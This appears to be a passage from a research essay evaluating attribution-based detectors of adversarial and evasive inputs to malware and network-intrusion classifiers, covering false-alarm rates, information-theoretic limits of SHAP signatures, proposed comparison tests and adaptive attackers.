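Güvenç Paltun and colleagues identify an important harmless outlier, a base station that is busy because many phones are trying to connect. One of their features falls both in a busy period and in an attack, because the base station receives fewer of the messages that complete a connection. The malicious phone doesn't send them during an attack, and some phones in a busy period never get the message they are supposed to answer. Güvenç Paltun and colleagues expect the five features together to separate the two cases, but report no test of this.

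Maseno and colleagues seem to have used failed attacks instead of clean inputs, so their test doesn't measure the false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic or for harmless but unusual traffic.

None of the three studies separately reports how often benign outliers were flagged. Gaps like this are common in security research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* examined 30 papers from leading conferences and found that more than half relied at least partly on laboratory tests without discussing their practical limits. In a survey of the papers' authors, 77% of those who replied agreed that the base-rate fallacy occurs frequently in the field.

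### Ways to reduce the false alarms

The defender can run the second stage only on inputs that the base classifier labels benign. This excludes no evasive inputs, since they all have that label, and it avoids repeat alarms about malware the base classifier has already caught. But it prevents few false alarms on a network where almost all traffic is benign. If the base classifier wrongly labels 1% of the 10 million clean flows malicious, 9.9 million remain, and a 0.45% false-positive rate produces 44,550 false alarms instead of 45,000. The base classifier adds 100,000 false alarms of its own.

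Separate thresholds for each kind of software or device would address benign outliers more directly. A backup server could have its own normal range, so its nightly transfers would no longer raise alarms. However, an attacker who controls the backup server, or can imitate it, would get the same wider range. For apps, the defender also needs a trustworthy way to assign the type, because if developers choose the category themselves, a stalkerware author can choose "parental control".

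Rare devices may never produce enough data for a strict threshold of their own, and a new release has no history. A device with 200 flows a day would take almost 14 years to produce the million flows needed to base a 0.001% threshold on ten examples. The defender would have to accept a looser threshold or group the device with similar ones.

Repeated false alarms are easier to prevent for files than for network flows because many computers may have identical copies of a file. Once an analyst has cleared a packed commercial program, the defender can add its cryptographic hash to a list of approved files, though each new version would need its own entry. Flows rarely repeat exactly, but the defender can group alarms from the same device or backup job, which could reduce thousands of alarms to a few cases.

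#### Ranking instead of blocking

The consequences of a false alarm depend on how the system responds to it. Güvenç Paltun and colleagues propose a system that automatically changes the label of a flagged input. For a base station that is merely busy, this could trigger the wrong response. They explain that an operator should act against the source of an attack, but should manage capacity and prioritize legitimate users when the load is just high.

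*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection* recommends accepting more false alarms and having analysts review them, because a stricter threshold may miss real attacks. That is reasonable for a few hundred alarms, but at five minutes each, 45,000 alarms would occupy about 470 analysts for an eight-hour day.

Ranking the alarms lets a smaller team start with the most suspicious. The Windows triage plan ranks each week's files by their estimated probability of being malware, and investigators examine as many as they have time for. One of its measures is how much of the list they must review to find 90% of the malware. Attributions help explain the plan's ranking but don't determine it. A second-stage detector would have to rank files by how unusual their signatures are.

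Such a ranking helps only if it places evasive inputs above benign outliers. Analysts who checked 200 of the 45,099 alarms at random would find an evasive flow about every other day. Sharma and colleagues found that many altered flows had reconstruction errors well above the threshold, which is encouraging, but their test can't rule out that a harmless flow from a rare device could have an even larger error.

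A sandbox could do much of the checking of flagged files before an analyst gets involved. The 280 alarms in the example week would be a manageable number of files to run. A flow that has already crossed the network can't be checked this way, although the defender can examine the device that sent it.

### A test that would settle the matter

A useful test would keep benign outliers in a separate group and report their false-alarm rate next to the overall rate. Researchers should choose these outliers by type before computing any attributions, because choosing harmless samples for their unusual attribution signatures would guarantee a high false-alarm rate.

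| Data | Benign outliers to include |
|---|---|
| Android | Parental-control, vehicle-tracking and anti-theft apps; messaging apps; apps from less common stores |
| Windows | Packed commercial programs; installers; software first released after the training period |
| Network traffic | Backups; large software updates; rare protocols; devices absent from training; legitimate busy periods |

The test files should be newer than the training files. The Windows triage plan is to train on the first 52 weeks of EMBER2024, fix all thresholds, and then test on the last 12 weeks. The plan also includes repeating the evaluation with a random split to measure how much mixing old and new files inflates the results. A second-stage detector could be tested the same way, with its thresholds set on clean files that come from the end of the training period and that the base classifier labels benign.

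Researchers would then run ordinary clean inputs, benign outliers and working evasive inputs through both stages. They should report the detection rate at overall false-alarm rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and also at 0.001% for flows. For each type of benign outlier, they should give the false-alarm rate at the same thresholds. If none of about 3,000 samples of a type raised an alarm, that would be enough to show that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. Some types should be absent from the detector's training data, since a real network will always produce new ones.

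Researchers should also count the evasive inputs whose feature vectors exactly match those of harmless samples. No second-stage detector can catch these inputs without also flagging the matching harmless samples, so their share of all evasive inputs shows how much of the problem lies in the features and can't be solved by a better attribution method.

Suppose a detector caught 80% of evasive Windows files at an overall false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A company could probably use it if it flagged 0.3% of packed commercial programs, but if it flagged 60% of them, it would mostly have learned to recognise packing.

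## Do attributions catch anything that simpler checks miss?

Attributions can't contain evidence of an attack that isn't already in the input or the base classifier. If the classifier, the background set and any random seed stay fixed, the attribution signature depends only on the feature vector. In principle, a detector that works on the raw features could do the same calculation and flag exactly the same inputs. Computing attributions is therefore worthwhile only if it puts the evidence in a form that a second-stage detector can use more easily.

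### The same information in another form

The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes the argument exact. Let X be the feature vector, let Y record whether someone has altered the sample, and let t be any fixed calculation. Then

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Shapley values add up to the classifier's score minus a constant, so anyone who has them can recover the score. The score therefore holds no more information about an attack than the Shapley values do, and the Shapley values hold no more than the feature vector.

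In an example from *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a model adds two features, x₁ and x₂. In the training data, x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, but in the new data the two ranges are swapped. The old input (0.3, 1.5) and the new input (1.5, 0.3) both score 1.8, so a check on the score can't separate them. Their attributions, measured from the training averages of 0.5 and 1.5, are −0.2 and 0 for the old input and +1.0 and −1.2 for the new one. The large opposing attributions distinguish the new input, but a simple range check would also catch it, because its x₁ is 1.5 and x₁ never exceeded 1 in training.

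For a linear model with independent features, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, give the Shapley value of feature i as

aᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where wᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ its average. Each attribution is just the raw value, shifted and multiplied by a fixed number. As long as no weight is zero, several kinds of second-stage detector would gain nothing from this. A decision tree could make the same splits on either version. Güvenç Paltun and colleagues' rule, which flags an input if any SHAP value is too many standard deviations from its mean, would flag the same inputs if it used the raw values, because the weight cancels out. Their base classifier is not linear, so in their case the two versions of the rule could give different results.

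### Why the form can matter

The data processing inequality assumes a detector with unlimited computing power and data. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. In theory, the message holds as much information as the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. Decryption creates usable information, even though it adds no information in the usual sense.

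Xu and colleagues measure this by limiting the observer to a family V of prediction rules. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average error that any rule in V can achieve when it predicts Y from X, where the error is minus the logarithm of the probability that the rule gave to the right answer. The usable information is the reduction in this error:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no input) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose a model computes f = A × B, where A and B are each −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the altered inputs are those where A equals B. The second-stage detector can only compare one number with a threshold. Neither A nor B alone shows whether an input was altered, so the raw features give this detector 0 bits of usable information. The Shapley value of each feature is AB/2, which is +0.5 for every altered input and −0.5 for every clean one. Either attribution therefore provides the full 1 bit, but so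 does the model's score, AB. Researchers who leave the score out of their comparison could therefore credit the attributions with information that the base classifier's score already provides.

A more flexible detector could learn to multiply A by B itself, but it would probably need more examples. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in estimating usable information from a sample. The bound is higher for more complex families of rules and typically falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

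Scarce data is a problem when detecting disguised malware. In the worked linear example, disguised malware had a large total absolute attribution, which is a weighted count of the strings in the app. A detector that received the raw strings could learn the same count, but on Drebin it would have to learn roughly 545,000 weights, perhaps from a few thousand altered apps. The base classifier has already learned its weights from more than 100,000 apps, and a detector that receives the attributions gets those weights through them.

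The base classifier's weights also influence which features the detector relies on. Many detectors penalise the square of each coefficient to avoid overfitting. If a feature's base weight is 0.1 rather than 2.0, a detector trained on attributions needs a coefficient 20 times as large to give that feature the same influence, and the penalty is 400 times as large. The detector will therefore rely more on the features that matter most to the base classifier. This should help when the attacker has changed those features, which is likely because changing them flips the verdict. It would hurt if the best clue were an accidental trace of the attack, such as an odd section name that the base classifier does not use.

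Mougan and colleagues provide some evidence that attributions can make a change easier to detect. They drew two sets of 50,000 samples, each with two features. Each feature had the same distribution in both sets, but the two features were independent in one set and had a correlation of 0.2 in the other. They trained boosted trees to predict the product of the two features. A statistical test on each raw feature found no difference between the sets (p = 0.33 and 0.60). The same test on the SHAP values found a difference, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

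This comparison puts the raw features at a disadvantage because the test examined them one at a time. In a sample of 50,000, a correlation typically varies by only about 0.004 by chance, so computing the correlation would have revealed a change of 0.2. Also, Mougan and colleagues compared whole data sets, whereas a second-stage detector has to judge a single input.

Attributions may also avoid some false alarms. If the model ignores a feature, its Shapley value stays at zero however much the feature changes, while a check on the raw features may raise an alarm. On Drebin, this could prevent false alarms on harmless apps that have rare component names with almost no weight in the model. The defender could get much of the same benefit by deleting such features from the raw vector.

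### A direct comparison

To test whether attributions help, researchers would train the same kind of second-stage detector four times on the same clean and altered samples. One version would receive the raw features, another the base classifier's neuron activations, a third its confidence score, and the fourth the attributions. If the base classifier uses decision trees, which have no neurons, the leaf that a sample reaches in each tree could replace the activations. The researchers would tune each version separately and compare detection rates at the same false-alarm rate.

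Repeating the test with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 altered samples would show whether attributions help mainly when data are scarce. If they do, their lead over the raw features should shrink as the training set grows. Another useful test would multiply each raw feature by a fixed measure of its importance. If that version did as well as the attributions, the defender would only need to know which features matter in general, and could skip explaining each sample.

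The studies in the next table each compared an attribution-based detector with something else, but none of them reports this comparison.

| Study | Compared with | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, images | Three detectors that use the network's internal activity | The same detector on pixels, internal activity or confidence |
| Fidel and colleagues, images | Published results for seven other detectors | The same detector on the neurons' activity |
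| Sharma and colleagues, traffic | A model described as adversarially trained | The same autoencoder on the 39 flow features |
| Güvenç Paltun and colleagues, traffic | Two other explanation methods | The same rule on the five raw features |

Yang and colleagues come closest to ruling out that a simple confidence check would do as well. In one test on CIFAR-10, they adjusted the Carlini–Wagner attack so that the spread of confidence was similar for the altered and original pictures. A confidence threshold would have separated the two poorly, yet their detector had an AUC of 0.840. The three detectors based on internal activity had AUCs between 0.620 and 0.649. But each of those detectors also processes its input in its own way, so the gap could come from the processing instead of the attributions.

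Fidel and colleagues did not test their detector on the neurons' activity alone, though this would take little extra work. In their CIFAR-10 network, only one layer separates the 64 neurons they explain from the output. If SHAP explains the ten class scores that this layer computes, each of the 640 numbers in a signature is one neuron's activity, shifted and multiplied by a fixed weight. If SHAP explains the probabilities instead, the calculation is no longer linear, but it still depends only on the same 64 activities. Their detector might do just as well on those 64 numbers without SHAP. At least three of the seven published detectors in their comparison use internal activity. Two of these had AUCs of about 0.86 and 0.92 on CIFAR-10, below their detector's 0.97, but the sets of attacks were different.

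Sharma and colleagues base their method on the idea that altered flows look like clean ones in the input space but have different attributions. They did not test whether the flows look alike. An autoencoder trained on the 39 raw features would test this, and if it caught the same altered flows as their method, the defender could leave out SHAP.

### Detectors that use no attributions

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tested raw features on Drebin, after reducing them to 955. They point out that some attacks are trivial to detect in this data. Every feature is 0 or 1, so a fractional value reveals the fast gradient sign method. A rule that checks for fractional values needs no second model and would never flag a genuine app.

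A statistical test that measures the distance between a batch of incoming samples and clean data can detect attacks that switch whole features on or off. JSMA, an attack that aims for few changes, altered only about two features per app, but the test still recognised a batch of 50 altered apps in all 200 trials. It accepted clean batches about 95% of the time. However, the test doesn't identify which apps were altered, and it becomes less reliable as the share of clean apps in the batch rises. Evasive apps are rare, so an ordinary batch of 50 would seldom contain more than one.

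Grosse and colleagues also tried simple outlier checks on single inputs and found that many could not handle so many features. Attributions might provide a better representation, but the researchers did not try them.

As an alternative, they added an extra output class for altered samples to the base classifier, a neural network, and retrained it on a mixture of two-thirds clean and one-third altered samples. The extra class caught 98.6% of the JSMA samples designed to fool an undefended network, and accuracy on clean apps fell by only about 0.2 percentage points. Most tests of attribution-based detectors also assume an attacker who knows the base classifier but not the defence. A detector trained on raw features can evidently also do very well against such an attacker.

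The result has weaknesses as evidence about evasion. Grosse and colleagues let the attack change any feature and did not consider whether the altered apps would still work. They also attacked the whole test set, and only about 4% of the apps in the collection are malware. If the altered samples had the same mix, most were harmless apps changed so that the classifier would label them malicious.

NeuroTrace, which Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues released in April 2026, records every neuron whose activity exceeds a threshold while the base classifier processes an input, along with the weighted connections between those neurons. A second neural network then classifies the resulting graph as clean or altered. The graph is still computed from the input and the model, so the data processing inequality applies to it too.

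Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues tested NeuroTrace on two malware classifiers, using one feature-space attack against each. One classifier uses EMBER features and was 94.56% accurate; the other uses program behaviour recorded in a sandbox and was 95.48% accurate. NeuroTrace scored 100% on accuracy, precision, recall and AUC in both cases, but the same table lists a detection rate of 0.0% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Perfect separation would make that detection rate 100%, so the zeros are probably a calculation error, though the researchers say the measure becomes unstable when the scores separate almost perfectly.

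A perfect result against a single attack may only mean that the attack was easy to detect. The paper does not check whether a simpler detector would have found the same samples, and it lists comparisons with detectors that don't use graphs as future work.

The same doubt applies to NeuroTrace's picture tests. When trained and tested on the same attack, NeuroTrace caught 89% to 99% of the altered pictures at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly ten times the largest change in Yang and colleagues' mixed-confidence PGD test, so a check on the pixels might have worked too.

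CIGA, the only other method in the NeuroTrace tests, does use attributions. It selects the important neurons with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network to find what contributed to it. CIGA detected 90.09% of the pictures altered with PGD, and NeuroTrace detected 99.75%. But NeuroTrace had altered pictures in its training data, while CIGA learns only from clean inputs, so the gap doesn't show that detection works better without attributions.

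NeuroTrace is also slow. Building the graph for one EMBER sample took 24.64 seconds on average in the paper's measurements, although another part of the paper estimates 5 to 10 milliseconds. At the measured speed, one machine would need almost 13 days to process the weekly batch of 45,000 files in the earlier example.

In *DeepProv*, Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) had already used such graphs to repair a classifier instead of guarding it. They compared the graphs of clean and altered inputs to find the neurons that behaved differently, then adjusted those neurons' activity or switched them off without retraining. Repairs to a single layer improved accuracy on altered inputs by about 55% on average. Repairing the base classifier this way would leave fewer evasive inputs for any second stage to catch.

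### Attackers who know about the second stage

Grosse and colleagues found that an attacker can gain a lot by knowing about the defence. When the attacker designed the altered apps on a copy of the network that included the extra class, the detection rate fell from 98.6% to 47.1%. When the attacker used the defended network itself, the retrained network was no more robust than the original, although the attacker had to change up to 5.8 features per app instead of 2.3. Bhusal and colleagues' attribution-based detector for images also did much worse against an informed attacker, while the published version of Yang and colleagues' paper reports competitive results for another such detector.

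The evidence for the other detectors is weaker. Sharma and colleagues' attacker tries only to change the base classifier's output. Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues say they have not tested attacks designed to fool both stages, and Fidel and colleagues leave such attacks for future work. Gradients are hard to compute through a SHAP calculation, but an attacker can also search by trial and error, as generators of evasive Windows files already do. An informed attacker can use every attack from the published tests and try others, so apart from sampling error, the detection rate against the best of these attacks can't be higher than the published rate and may be much lower.
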